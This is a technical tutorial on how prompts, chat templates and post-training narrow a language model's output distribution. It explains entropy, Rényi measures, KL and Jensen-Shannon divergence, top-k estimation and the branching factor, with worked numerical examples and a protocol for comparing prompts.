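# How prompts narrow a language model's output distribution, and how to measure it

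## Next-token distributions, prompts and the meaning of collapse

A large language model produces text one small piece, or token, at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and a separate routine picks one. The preceding text, including the user's prompt, changes those probabilities. It can leave hundreds of plausible continuations or put nearly all the probability on one. People who use chat models to write, brainstorm or simulate surveys often run into the second case, which is usually called "collapse", although that word covers several different things.

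### From logits to a sampled token

Language models process text as tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Each model has a fixed vocabulary, typically of 50,000 to 200,000 tokens according to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), an introduction to language models for researchers. Given some text, the model's last layer computes a number called a logit for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing each result by their sum. These probabilities are the next-token distribution. In Barolo's example, after "The study found that" a model might give 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men" and 3% to "students", with the rest spread thinly over thousands of other tokens.

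Most systems then draw a token at random in proportion to its probability, after one or two adjustments. Temperature, written T, divides every logit before the softmax:

p_i = exp(u_i / T) / Σ_j exp(u_j / T)

Here u_i is the logit of token i. A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution and a temperature above 1 flattens it. As T approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. Top-p truncation keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, discards the rest, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) proposed this method under the name nucleus sampling.

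Suppose a model had only four tokens to choose from after the request "Name a tree", with invented logits of 3, 2, 1 and 0:

| Token | Logit | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 2 | T = 1, top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| oak | 3 | 0.644 | 0.865 | 0.455 | 0.665 |
| maple | 2 | 0.237 | 0.117 | 0.276 | 0.245 |
| pine | 1 | 0.087 | 0.016 | 0.167 | 0.090 |
| birch | 0 | 0.032 | 0.002 | 0.102 | 0 |

At T = 1, oak and maple have a combined probability of 0.88, just below the top-p threshold of 0.9, so truncation also keeps pine and drops birch. Changing T doesn't change the order of the tokens. The ratio between any two tokens' probabilities depends only on the gap between their logits divided by T, so oak is 2.7 times as likely as maple at T = 1 and 7.4 times as likely at T = 0.5.

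By the same arithmetic, raising the temperature does little once a distribution has become very narrow. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found gaps of more than 14 between the top two logits for certain requests to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Turning a gap of 14 into a 70/30 split requires 14/T = ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85, so T must be about 17. OpenAI's interface allowed a temperature of at most 2, which still leaves the top token about 1,100 times as likely as the second.

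Truncation exists because the full distribution has a long, unreliable tail. Holtzman and colleagues found that sampling from GPT-2's full distribution gave incoherent text, because tens of thousands of tokens, each very unlikely, together held too much probability. Searching for the most likely continuation gave bland text that fell into loops. They also found that the number of tokens holding most of the probability ranges from one to about a thousand, depending on the position, so a narrow distribution at a single position is not unusual. Measured spread also depends on whether a study computes it before or after truncation. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, for example, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) compute it from the truncated distribution, with p set at 0.9 in their main experiments, so their measure excludes the tail.

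### What stands before the token

A model's probability for a whole text is the product of its probabilities for each token given all the earlier ones. Yang and colleagues write each factor as P(y_t | x, y_1 … y_{t−1}), where x is the prompt and the y's are the output tokens. The distribution for y_t depends on everything before it, including the instructions, the user's question, line breaks, special tokens that never appear on screen, and the output so far. Once a token is sampled, it affects the distributions for later tokens in the same way the prompt does.

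A priming condition is a controlled difference in this earlier text. The experimenter takes two contexts that differ in one respect and compares the distributions that follow, with the same model and the same sampling settings. Five kinds recur in the research:

- chat format and role, meaning the special tokens and labels that mark the user's and the assistant's turns (the chat template), or an instruction to answer as a certain persona;
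- supplied openings, or prefills, where someone other than the model writes the first words of the reply;
- examples and hints, such as a few solved cases before the question or a suggested answer inside it;
- the model's own text, which grows with every token it generates;
- requests for a random or free choice, such as a die roll or "pick any tree you like", where the wording of the request is itself the condition under study.

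In ordinary use, several of these act at once. The fiftieth token of a chat reply follows a template, a question, perhaps a persona and 49 tokens of the model's own text, so comparing typical outputs from two products gives little evidence of which of these inputs narrowed the distribution.

### Base models and post-trained models

The same prompt can also give very different distributions in two models that share most of their training. Developers first train a network to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, adjusting it to lower the surprise, which is the negative log probability it assigned to the token that came next. The result is a base model, which continues text and has no particular tendency to reply to it. Given "Name a tree", a base model may well continue with "Name a flower. Name a bird.", as if the prompt came from a school worksheet.

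Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, usually in three stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate good responses to example prompts, including their format and style.

Preference optimisation uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as better. The common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first trains a second model to score responses roughly as people would, then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly.

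In reinforcement learning more generally, the model writes responses, a reward scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of training-data detection, describes a widely used version called GRPO, in which the model writes a group of responses to each question and the algorithm compares each response with the rest of its group. The reward may come from a program, such as a unit test or an exact-match check on a mathematical answer. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practical book on such training, says that SFT teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards teaches judgment.

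Most companies keep the intermediate models private. Later experiments rely heavily on Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, because its developers released the data and the saved model from every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a base model trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens before two shorter rounds of further text prediction. Two families of assistants, Think and Instruct, then go through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in that order. A third family, RL-Zero, skips the first two stages and applies reinforcement learning to the base model. The second round of base training deliberately included instruction data and reasoning traces, so the base model had already seen a good deal of assistant-like text before post-training began. This complicates any comparison with "the base".

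### Narrowing, and what makes it collapse

Narrowing is any decrease in the spread of a distribution between two conditions, whether or not it is harmful. The usual measure of spread is entropy, the average surprise. After "The capital of France is", a good model should put most of its probability on "Paris", so a prompt that raises that probability from 60% to 99% narrows the distribution and improves it. "Name a tree" has hundreds of right answers. A model that always returns "oak" is right each time, and the fault, if it is one, shows only over many calls.

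A small change of wording can move a request from one case to the other. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, compare "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?", which has one answer, with "Name one Spanish-speaking country", which has many. A request to roll an imaginary die has six answers, which should come up equally often. Other requests call for sameness in one respect and variety in another. For example, the number of divisors of 196 is fixed, but there is more than one way to work it out. Jain and colleagues sort requests into eight such categories. In a small check with 22 annotators, half used the categories to label pairs of responses "same" or "different", and half used their own judgment. The two groups' majority labels correlated at 0.90, so the categories seem to match what people already regard as a real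 difference.

Collapse is a stronger word than narrowing because it means that a distribution is narrower than it should be. Studies take their standard for how wide it should be from four sources.

The cleanest comparison is with a known target, where the request itself states the distribution. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o, 200 times at temperature 1, to return A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. It returned A every time. They measure the error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the requested and observed probabilities. It is 0 for a perfect match, 1 for no overlap, and 0.3 here. When they swapped the two probabilities, the model returned B every time, so the output responded to the requested probabilities but did not match them. Asked to write the distribution down in a single call, the same model gave 0.70 and 0.30,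 which makes it hard to defend the narrow output as appropriate.

When the target is known, too much variety also counts as an error. An even split between A and B would be more diverse than the 70/30 target but would still miss it by 0.2. For this reason, *Sample What You Say* (2026) argues that methods for restoring diversity cannot replace matching a stated distribution. The drawback of using a known target is that few real requests specify one.

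Without one, researchers can compare the model with itself under another prompt. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) defines "diversity collapse" as output diversity under the full chat template that is far below the diversity under a plain instruction. In one test, the researchers generated 1,024 news headlines under each format. The plain instruction produced a mix that included sport, health and politics, while the template produced overwhelmingly science headlines. The comparison is useful because the model's weights are identical in both runs, so the difference must come from the context. But it can't establish which prompt gives the right spread. The plain prompt's spread might be wider partly because it draws looser answers. The definition also gives no threshold for "far below".

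Most people who say that post-training causes collapse are comparing the post-trained model with its base model. But a base model's variety includes its mistakes. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) sampled 16 outputs per prompt from Olmo 3 models and measured how far the outputs differed in meaning, first across all of them and then across only the correct ones. The loss that persists among correct outputs is genuine narrowing, and the rest comes from the removal of errors. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable formatting instructions, about 83% of the lost diversity was genuine narrowing. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, the figure was 38%, so most of what disappeared there was wrong code. Base models are also unreliable samplers. Jang and colleagues tested three, and each missed two of five stated targets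 by a wide margin.

The fourth reference is the set of valid answers. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) compares A, the set of all valid answers to a question, with A′, the set of answers a model gives. Coverage is the part of A that is also in A′, and it counts as narrow when this overlap contains fewer than a threshold of τ answers. Mathematicians have at least 200 proofs that there are infinitely many primes, but leading models, sampled ten times each, produced only Euclid's. When asked 100 times to write about a famous physicist, they named about 6% of the people on the corresponding Wikipedia list, most often Einstein.

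This reference needs no second model or prompt, but someone has to decide what counts as valid, and τ depends on the task and on what users expect. Ten samples could show at most ten proofs. Coverage also ignores frequency, so a model that names Einstein 95 times and five other physicists once each has the same coverage as one that divides its answers evenly among the six.

Whether a result counts as collapse can depend on the reference. Suppose that a base model, asked for the 70/30 split, returns A and B equally often, and that its post-trained version returns exactly 70/30. The post-trained distribution is narrower than the base model's, but it now matches the target. Similarly, a model that always gives Euclid's proof passes any test of accuracy but covers very little of the list of known proofs. A finding of collapse is therefore hard to interpret without its reference, and two findings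 with different references may not be about the same thing.

### The separate problem of "model collapse"

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) uses "model collapse" for a different process from the narrowing caused by prompts. It occurs over generations of training, as each new model learns from text that earlier models wrote. Rare content disappears first. Later, the model's distribution bears little resemblance to the original and often has much less variance.

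Their simplest argument relies only on sampling. An item with probability 1/M has roughly a 37% chance of not appearing in a dataset of M draws. If it doesn't appear and the next model copies the observed frequencies exactly, the item's probability becomes zero and it can never return. After enough generations, only one outcome remains. In their experiments with a small language model, performance degraded over successive generations, but keeping a random 10% of the original data in each round limited the degradation to a minor level.

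Researchers disagree about how far this threatens real systems. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, report that it is generally considered irreversible. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers, found eight definitions of model collapse, and argued that many of the alarming results assume that developers discard all earlier data at every generation. The 10% experiment gives their view some support. Schaeffer and colleagues also distinguish these forecasts from the loss of diversity in present-day models, which they consider a real problem. That loss has been called "mode collapse" since reports in 2022. The web page *Generative AI mode collapse* uses the term for the variety that models lose after preference training.

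Model collapse requires retraining, whereas a prompt narrows a model's output distribution without changing its weights, and removing the prompt undoes the effect. The two can still reinforce each other. Xie and Hu point out that low temperature and a small top-p cut rare content out of generated text, and if that text becomes training data, the next model's distribution starts with a thinner tail.

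A model's output can also be fed back to it as input, without any training. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) asked models to rephrase a sentence, then to rephrase the result, for 50 rounds. Under greedy decoding, one model soon only alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". With random sampling, the chains kept producing new sentences for much longer. The researchers also show that such a loop can raise or lower diversity, depending on the temperature and the starting sentence.

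## Measuring spread at one token and comparing prompts

To show that a prompt narrows a model's output, a researcher needs a measure of the spread of a next-token distribution and a way to compare the distributions that two prompts produce. Several measures of spread are common, and which of two distributions is narrower can depend on the measure used.

### Measures of spread

As a formula, entropy, or average surprise, is

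H = −Σ_i p_i ln p_i

Entropy is measured in nats when it is computed with the natural logarithm. Many papers use base 2 and report bits; one bit is 0.693 nats. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability. It is highest when all V tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely. This maximum is ln V, or 11.5 nats for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

The exponential of entropy, exp(H), is the effective number of choices. A fair coin has an entropy of 0.693 nats and two effective choices, and a fair die has 1.79 nats and six. The branching factor extends this idea from a single token to whole answers. A simpler measure is the top probability, which is the probability of the most likely token.

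Entropy and top probability both belong to a family called the Rényi entropies, which *Richness Is Not Evenness* (2026) applies to next-token distributions:

H_α = ln(Σ_i p_i^α) / (1 − α)

The order α controls how much weight the likely tokens get. Order 0 is the logarithm of the number of tokens with nonzero probability. A softmax gives every token some probability, so order 0 equals ln V for every prompt and is informative only after truncation. As α approaches 1, the formula becomes ordinary entropy. Order 2 is −ln C, where C = Σ p_i² is the chance that two independent draws give the same token. Infinite order, called min-entropy, is −ln(max p_i) and depends only on the top probability. For a given distribution, the value never rises as α increases.

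Vocabulary sizes differ between models, so some researchers divide the entropy H by its maximum, ln V, where V is the vocabulary size. *The Randomness Floor* (Hryszko, 2026) uses 1 − H/ln V, which rises from 0 for a uniform distribution to 1 when a single token is certain.

When a question has a fixed set of answers, a researcher can also keep only the probabilities of those answers, rescale them to sum to 1, and compute the entropy of the result.

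### Same top probability, different tails

Suppose a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens answers a yes-or-no question. In distribution A, "Yes" has probability 0.6 and "No" has 0.4. In distribution B, "Yes" also has 0.6, but the other 0.4 is spread over 400 tokens with 0.001 each. One of the 400 is "No", and the rest begin longer replies, such as "That" or "It".

| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
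| Top probability | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Min-entropy (nats) | 0.511 | 0.511 |
| Order-2 Rényi entropy (nats) | 0.654 | 1.021 |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.673 | 3.070 |
| Effective number of choices | 1.96 | 21.5 |
| 1 − H/ln V | 0.942 | 0.733 |
| Entropy over "Yes" and "No" only (nats) | 0.673 | 0.012 |

Top probability and min-entropy don't reflect the difference, because they depend only on the most likely token. Entropy does reflect it, but doesn't depend on which tokens have which probabilities. It would still be 3.07 nats if the 400 tokens in the tail were misspellings of "No", or if "Yes" and "No" swapped probabilities. The effective number of choices has the same limitations and is easy to misread. A value of 21 for B doesn't mean that 21 tokens share the probability equally, since one token takes 60% of the draws.

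*Beyond Entropy* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning, favors order 2 because squaring the probabilities suppresses noise from very unlikely tokens. Each tail token in B adds only a millionth to C. This helps if the tail is noise, but B's tail holds 40% of the probability, and order 2 gives B only 2.8 effective choices.

Normalising makes the number harder to interpret, since a reader needs V to recover the entropy. The normalised score also depends on tokens the model never uses. If the developers doubled the vocabulary to 200,000 by adding tokens with zero probability, B would score 0.749 instead of 0.733, even though the model's output would be the same.

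Computing the entropy over only the two options reverses the ranking. B now looks nearly certain, because "Yes" is 600 times as likely as "No" and the calculation ignores the 40% of cases in which the reply begins with something else. Reporting the total probability of the two options alongside the entropy fixes this. That total is 1.00 for A and 0.601 for B.

Full-vocabulary entropy has the opposite problem on multiple-choice questions, since it measures how varied the opening of the reply is, regardless of the answer. Vera (2026), in *Intention Collapse*, measured it on two multiple-choice benchmarks and one with free-form answers, and cautioned against reading it as uncertainty about the answer. Vera recommended computing entropy over only the option letters for multiple-choice questions, but could not report it because the saved files held only total entropies. Storing the log probability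 of each option would allow a similar study to report it.

### Divergence between two prompts

Two prompts can produce equally narrow distributions that favour different tokens. Suppose one wording of a question gives (0.9, 0.1) over "Yes" and "No", and another gives (0.1, 0.9). Both distributions have an entropy of 0.325 nats, so entropy does not change even though the favoured answer does. A divergence between the two distributions measures the size of that shift.

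The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is

D_KL(P‖Q) = Σ_i p_i ln(p_i / q_i)

This is the average extra surprise from predicting with Q when the tokens really come from P. For the two wordings it is 0.8 × ln 9 = 1.758 nats. Swapping P and Q usually changes the value. If P is (0.9, 0.1) and Q is an even split, it is 0.368 nats, and with the two swapped it is 0.511. It has no upper limit, and becomes infinite if Q gives zero probability to a token that P can produce. A softmax never gives an exact zero, but top-p truncation sets the probability of thousands of tokens to zero, so the KL divergence between two truncated distributions is often infinite.

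The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence avoids both difficulties by comparing each distribution with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

JS(P, Q) = H(M) − [H(P) + H(Q)]/2

Nielsen (2021), in *Jensen-Shannon divergence and diversity index*, traces this formula to a 1991 paper by Jianhua Lin. The divergence has the same value in both directions and works even if the two distributions share no tokens, in which case it reaches its maximum of ln 2, or 0.693 nats. Like KL, it doesn't account for what tokens mean, so a prompt that always yields "Yes" and one that always yields "Sure" are as far apart as possible.

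Two distributions can diverge widely without one being narrower than the other. The two wordings above produce equally narrow distributions with a JS divergence of 0.368 nats, so a comparison should report the change in entropy as well as the divergence.

### Spread within prompts and between them

The JS formula extends to any number of prompts. If P_1 … P_n are their distributions and w_1 … w_n are weights that sum to 1, rearranging it gives

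H(Σ_k w_k P_k) = Σ_k w_k H(P_k) + JS(P_1, …, P_n)

The left side is the entropy of all the answers pooled. The right side is the average entropy within each prompt plus the divergence between the prompts, which is never negative. *Measuring and Analyzing Intelligence via Contextual Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same identity to contexts drawn at random from a text. It calls the divergence term information gain, because it is the average reduction in entropy from knowing the context.

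The two wordings have a pooled distribution of (0.5, 0.5). The table compares them with two prompts that each give an even split.

| Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Pooled entropy | Average within prompts | Between prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

The pooled answers are evenly split in both rows. In the first row, though, each prompt nearly determines the answer, and 53% of the pooled entropy comes from the difference between the prompts. This can easily happen when a researcher surveys a model and lists the options in both orders to cancel out any preference for the first one. If the model picks the first option nine times in ten, the combined results will show an even split, and the model will seem undecided even though it gives nearly the same answer every time for a given order. A researcher who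 used only one order would report a firm opinion when the model only prefers whichever option comes first.

Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, make a similar split for paraphrases, such as "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" and "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?" They turn each sampled answer into a vector that represents its meaning, then divide the total variance of the vectors into variance within each paraphrase and variance between paraphrases. They measure prompt sensitivity as the share of the total that is between paraphrases. With variance, they don't have to sort answers into separate classes, and two similar answers count as closer than two unrelated ones. The result depends on how well the vectors capture meaning.

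They call the between part epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge, and the within part aleatoric, meaning that several outcomes are possible. Those labels don't follow from the arithmetic. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) uses different interpretations of an ambiguous question as the contexts. The between part then reflects the question's ambiguity, and the paper labels it aleatoric.

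Both parts can be computed exactly when the full distributions are available, but estimates from small samples exaggerate the between part. Suppose two prompts each give an even split between the same two answers, and a researcher draws one answer from each prompt. The estimated divergence is 0.693 nats if the answers differ and zero if they match. Each outcome is equally likely, so the estimate averages 0.347 nats, although the true divergence is zero. Cox and colleagues tried several ways of allocating six samples, ranging from one answer for each of six paraphrases to six answers for one wording. Using six paraphrases gives the broadest pooled estimate, but it can't separate the two parts because one answer per paraphrase doesn't show how much answers to the same paraphrase vary.

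### A protocol for comparing prompts

The measured position should be the same in every condition. The usual choice, which Vera used throughout, is the end of the prompt, just before the first token of the reply, because no sampled text comes between the prompt and the measurement. At any later position, a difference may come from the prompt or from what the model has already written. But the first token often determines only whether the reply opens with "The" or "Sure". Researchers who want to measure at a later position can add the same fixed text after both prompts. Vera also warns that small changes at the end of a prompt, such as a different separator, can shift the entropy, so the last few tokens before the measured position should match.

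Length and content should match too. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) paired open requests such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting" with specific ones about haggis that had the same number of tokens. To isolate the effect of formatting, it placed identical replies in the assistant's turn, in the user's turn and in plain text with no chat template.

It is easy to control for the wrong length when comparing prompts. Vera compared an instruction to answer directly with one to think step by step, and added a "babble" instruction that asked for a long stream of unrelated thoughts. The babble instruction helps to show whether longer output alone improves accuracy. But it can't control for length in the entropy comparison, because Vera measured entropy before the model produced any output. A length control for entropy would require prompts of equal length.

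Prompts being compared should differ in only one element. If that element is a word, the result also depends on the word that replaces it, and a single replacement might be unusual. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by averaging over every token that could appear in the same position, weighting each by its probability given the rest of the prompt. The score is calculated by dividing the response's probability given the actual prompt by its probability under that average, then taking the logarithm. A positive score means the actual word made the response more likely.

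A content-free control replaces the question with something meaningless but keeps the template and length the same. If the distribution is just as narrow, the narrowness can't come from the question's content. Hryszko used empty strings, random characters, nonsense syllables and stubs such as "The", and noted that even an "empty" prompt contains a start-of-text token. No control is perfectly neutral, so it is safer to use several kinds.

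Temperature and truncation can change the measured entropy, so every report should state both settings. Some studies, including *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025), compute entropy after dividing the logits by the temperature. With the same model and prompt, the invented "Name a tree" distribution from the previous section has an entropy of 0.95 nats at temperature 1, 0.46 at 0.5, 1.25 at 2, and 0.83 at temperature 1 with top-p at 0.9.

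Truncation can also make a small change look like a collapse. Suppose one prompt gives two tokens probabilities of 0.89 and 0.11, and another gives them 0.91 and 0.09. The entropies are 0.347 and 0.303 nats, a difference of 0.044. Top-p sampling at 0.9 keeps both tokens under the first prompt but only one under the second, whose entropy drops to zero. The difference is now 0.347 nats, about eight times as large. Researchers should therefore use temperature 1 without truncation to study the model itself, and a product's own settings to study what its users receive.

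The last step is to estimate how much the result depends on the choice of prompts, which can be done with a bootstrap. The researcher computes the change in entropy for each matched pair of prompts, then draws the same number of pairs at random with replacement and averages their changes. After a thousand or more such draws, the middle 95% of the averages forms a confidence interval. The researcher should resample prompt pairs instead of individual tokens, because tokens in one reply depend on each other. Twenty prompts with replies of 500 tokens provide 10,000 entropy values, but treating those values as independent would make the interval far too narrow.

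### Answers that take several tokens

Models often split an answer into more than one token, and a single answer can have several spellings. One of these raises the measured entropy and the other lowers it.

Suppose a question has the options New York, New Jersey and Texas. The first token is "New" with probability 0.6 or "Texas" with probability 0.4, and after "New" the two states are equally likely. The first-token entropy is 0.673 nats. Multiplying the token probabilities along each string gives the three options probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The entropy over the options is 1.089 nats, so the first-token entropy leaves out more than a third of the spread.

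If the tokens are "Yes" with probability 0.3, "yes" with 0.3 and "No" with 0.4, the token entropy is 1.089 nats. This overstates the spread, because there are only two answers, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and an entropy of 0.673 nats. An option's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the strings that express it, and each string's probability is the product of its token probabilities. If one option begins another, as "New York" begins "New York City", the calculation also needs the probability that the answer stops after the shorter one. Free-form answers have too many possible strings for this, so semantic entropy uses groups of sampled answers instead.

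### When only the top tokens are visible

Researchers who run a model on their own computers can read the whole distribution, but commercial interfaces show much less of it. OpenAI's developer reference page *Create chat completion* lists a limit of 20 tokens per position and notes that support for such settings varies among models, particularly the newer reasoning models.

The 20 most likely tokens are often enough to estimate entropy. In *HALT*, Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026) found that these tokens held between 95% and 99.7% of the probability across 12 models, compared with 57% to 65% for the top token alone. They conclude that entropy computed from 20 tokens is close to the full value, and *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.999 between the two. But a correlation can be close to 1 even if every estimate is too low, and an omitted 5% of the probability is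 not negligible. The omitted tokens add the most entropy when they are all equally likely, as *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) points out. If n omitted tokens share probability r equally, they add r ln(n/r). For a vocabulary of 100,000, that is at most 0.05 nats when the top 20 hold 99.7%, and 0.73 nats when they hold 95%.

Distribution B is a hard case. The interface would return "Yes" and 19 tokens with 0.001 each, hiding 38.1% of the probability. The estimated entropy depends heavily on what the researcher does about the rest:

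| Treatment of the hidden 38.1% | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| Ignore it and rescale the top 20 | 0.228 |
| Count it as one extra token | 0.805 |
| Assume each hidden token is as likely as the 20th | 3.070 |
| Spread it over all 99,980 remaining tokens | 5.192 |
| True value | 3.070 |

*Entropy Heat-Mapping* (2025), which uses entropy to find errors in scanned text, shows that counting the tail as one token never overestimates the entropy. The interface returns tokens in order of probability, so no hidden token can be more likely than the last one shown, which gives a tighter lower limit. In B, each hidden token has a surprise of at least −ln 0.001, or 6.91 nats. The resulting limit equals the true entropy only because B has a flat tail. Spreading the hidden probability evenly across the hidden tokens gives the upper limit.

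The choice of treatment matters much less when little probability is hidden. According to *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026), the single-token and even-spread treatments should give nearly identical estimates of how a divergence changes in training when the top tokens hold most of the probability. The hidden amount is 1 minus the sum of the returned probabilities. *Beyond Parallel Blindness* (2026) reports it with every estimate; it averaged 0.022% in a sample of 120 positions from a commercial model. The documentation of *logprobe*, a small open-source tool for such checks, gives 1.15% for a piece of creative writing by GPT-4o-mini with 20 tokens visible, and 30% for a short GPT-2 text with five.

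Some interfaces return no probabilities, so spread has to be estimated by repeated sampling. Samples can't rule out a small tail. On their own, the 200 identical answers that Jang and colleagues got from GPT-4o are consistent with the other answer having a probability of 1.5%. Order 2 has an advantage with samples because the share of matching pairs is an unbiased estimate of C. *Richness Is Not Evenness* notes that taking the logarithm makes the estimate biased.

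### Converting the "Randomness Floor" back into nats

Normalised scores are hard to compare with results from other studies unless you convert them back to entropy. For example, Hryszko reports 1 − H/ln V, averaged over generated text, for several open models. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scores about 0.30 on neutral prompts and between 0.34 and 0.36 on prompts from news, fiction, Wikipedia and code.

This model has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so ln V is 11.76. Multiplying that by 1 minus the score gives an average entropy of roughly 8.3 nats on neutral prompts and 7.5 to 7.8 on the others. At 8 nats, the model would have about 3,000 effective choices per token.

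Other entropy measurements are far lower. For the closely related Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, G. and Lindsey report median entropies of 0.02 nats on the model's own chat text and 1.74 on web text, or 1.02 and 5.7 effective choices. With the same vocabulary size, these would score 0.998 and 0.85 on Hryszko's scale. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) finds an average surprise of 2.56 nats per token when a language model reads ordinary text. Average surprise and average entropy are different quantities, but they should be close in a model that predicts text well.

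Neither Hryszko nor G. and Lindsey makes this comparison, and their set-ups differ. One study used averages and the other medians, but that can't account for the gap. If half of all positions were at or below 1.74 nats and the other half were at the maximum of 11.76, the average would be at most 6.75. A mix-up between bits and nats wouldn't be enough either, since 8.3 bits is 5.7 nats, still well above 1.74. Hryszko also used a compressed version of a newer model, different prompts and temperatures from 0.7 to 1.3. These could explain some of the difference, but probably not several hundred times as many effective choices.

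The paper's figures give another reason to doubt its scores. Within a single generation, the transformers' scores have an average standard deviation of 0.44. For a quantity that lies between 0 and 1 and averages 0.30, the largest possible standard deviation is √(0.30 × 0.70) = 0.46. A standard deviation this close to the maximum means that almost every position scores near 0 or near 1, and that the distribution is nearly uniform over the entire vocabulary at roughly 70% of positions. Text sampled from such distributions would consist mostly of random tokens. Blank logit vectors at those positions would produce the same pattern. They would also explain why temperature hardly affected the transformers' scores, because dividing equal logits by any number leaves them equal. This explanation is a guess, but someone should be able to test it with the paper's public code and data. Until then, the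 paper's scores are not a safe baseline for how narrow a transformer's distribution is without a meaningful prompt.

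## Measuring the spread of whole answers

The entropy of a single next-token distribution can overstate or understate how much a model's answers vary, as the earlier examples with "Yes" and "New York" showed. The token that distinguishes the answers can also come late. If every reply to a question about drinks begins "I would go with" and ends with "tea" or "coffee", each half the time, the first four tokens have zero entropy and the answers differ only in the fifth.

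Some measures of complete answers add up the model's own probabilities along each answer. Others compare a batch of sampled answers with one another.

### The branching factor

Yang and colleagues treat generation as a walk down a tree, where each token is a choice of branch and each complete answer is a leaf. The branching factor is the effective number of branches per step.

The derivation starts from the chain rule, which splits the entropy of an answer of N tokens into a sum over positions:

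H(Y_1 … Y_N | x) = Σ_t H(Y_t | x, Y_1 … Y_{t−1})

The entropy at position t depends on what the model has already written, so each term averages that entropy over all possible beginnings, weighted by their probabilities.

The exponential of the total, exp(H), is the effective number of answers. Real trees are irregular, so Yang and colleagues replace them with a balanced tree of the same depth that has B branches at every step. A balanced tree has B^N leaves. Setting B^N equal to exp(H) and solving for B gives the branching factor:

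B = exp(H / N)

Suppose a model writes three-word sentences that begin with "The" or "A", each with probability 0.5. After "The", it always writes "cat", then either "slept" or "ran" with equal probability. After "A", it writes "dog" or "fox" with equal probability. It always follows "dog" with "barked", and follows "fox" with one of four equally likely words.

| Text so far | Probability of reaching it | Entropy of the next word (nats) | Product |
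|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 1 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| The | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.347 |
| The cat | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.347 |
| A dog | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| A fox | 0.25 | 1.386 | 0.347 |

Before rounding, the products add up to 1.733 nats. The tree has seven leaves but exp(1.733) = 5.7 effective leaves, because each fox sentence has a probability of 1/16 and each of the others has a probability of 1/4. The branching factor is exp(1.733/3) = 1.78.

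### Estimating it from 50 answers

A real model's tree has too many leaves to list, so Yang and colleagues sample 50 answers to each prompt. For a short answer, they compute the exact entropy of the truncated distribution at each position and take the average. For a long answer, they divide the negative log likelihood, which is the total surprise of the tokens the model drew, by the answer's length. They recommend switching from the first method to the second at a length between 20 and 50 tokens. They then average the 50 values and take the exponential to get the prompt's branching factor. A dataset's branching factor is the average over its prompts.

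A token's surprise can be used to estimate entropy because entropy is the expected surprise. The two can differ widely at a single position. If the next token is "yes" with probability 0.9 and "no" with probability 0.1, the entropy is 0.325 nats, but the surprise is 0.105 nats for "yes" and 2.303 for "no". These differences are uncorrelated across positions, so they largely cancel out over a long answer, and the variance of their average shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of tokens. In tests with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average surprise became fairly stable after about 20 tokens. Using surprise also saves memory because it requires only the probabilities of the tokens drawn.

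The branching factor is an average, so very different trees can have the same value. Yang and colleagues give an example with two-token answers. In one tree, each token is an even choice between two options. In the other, the first token is an even choice among four options and fully determines the second. Both trees have a branching factor of 2.

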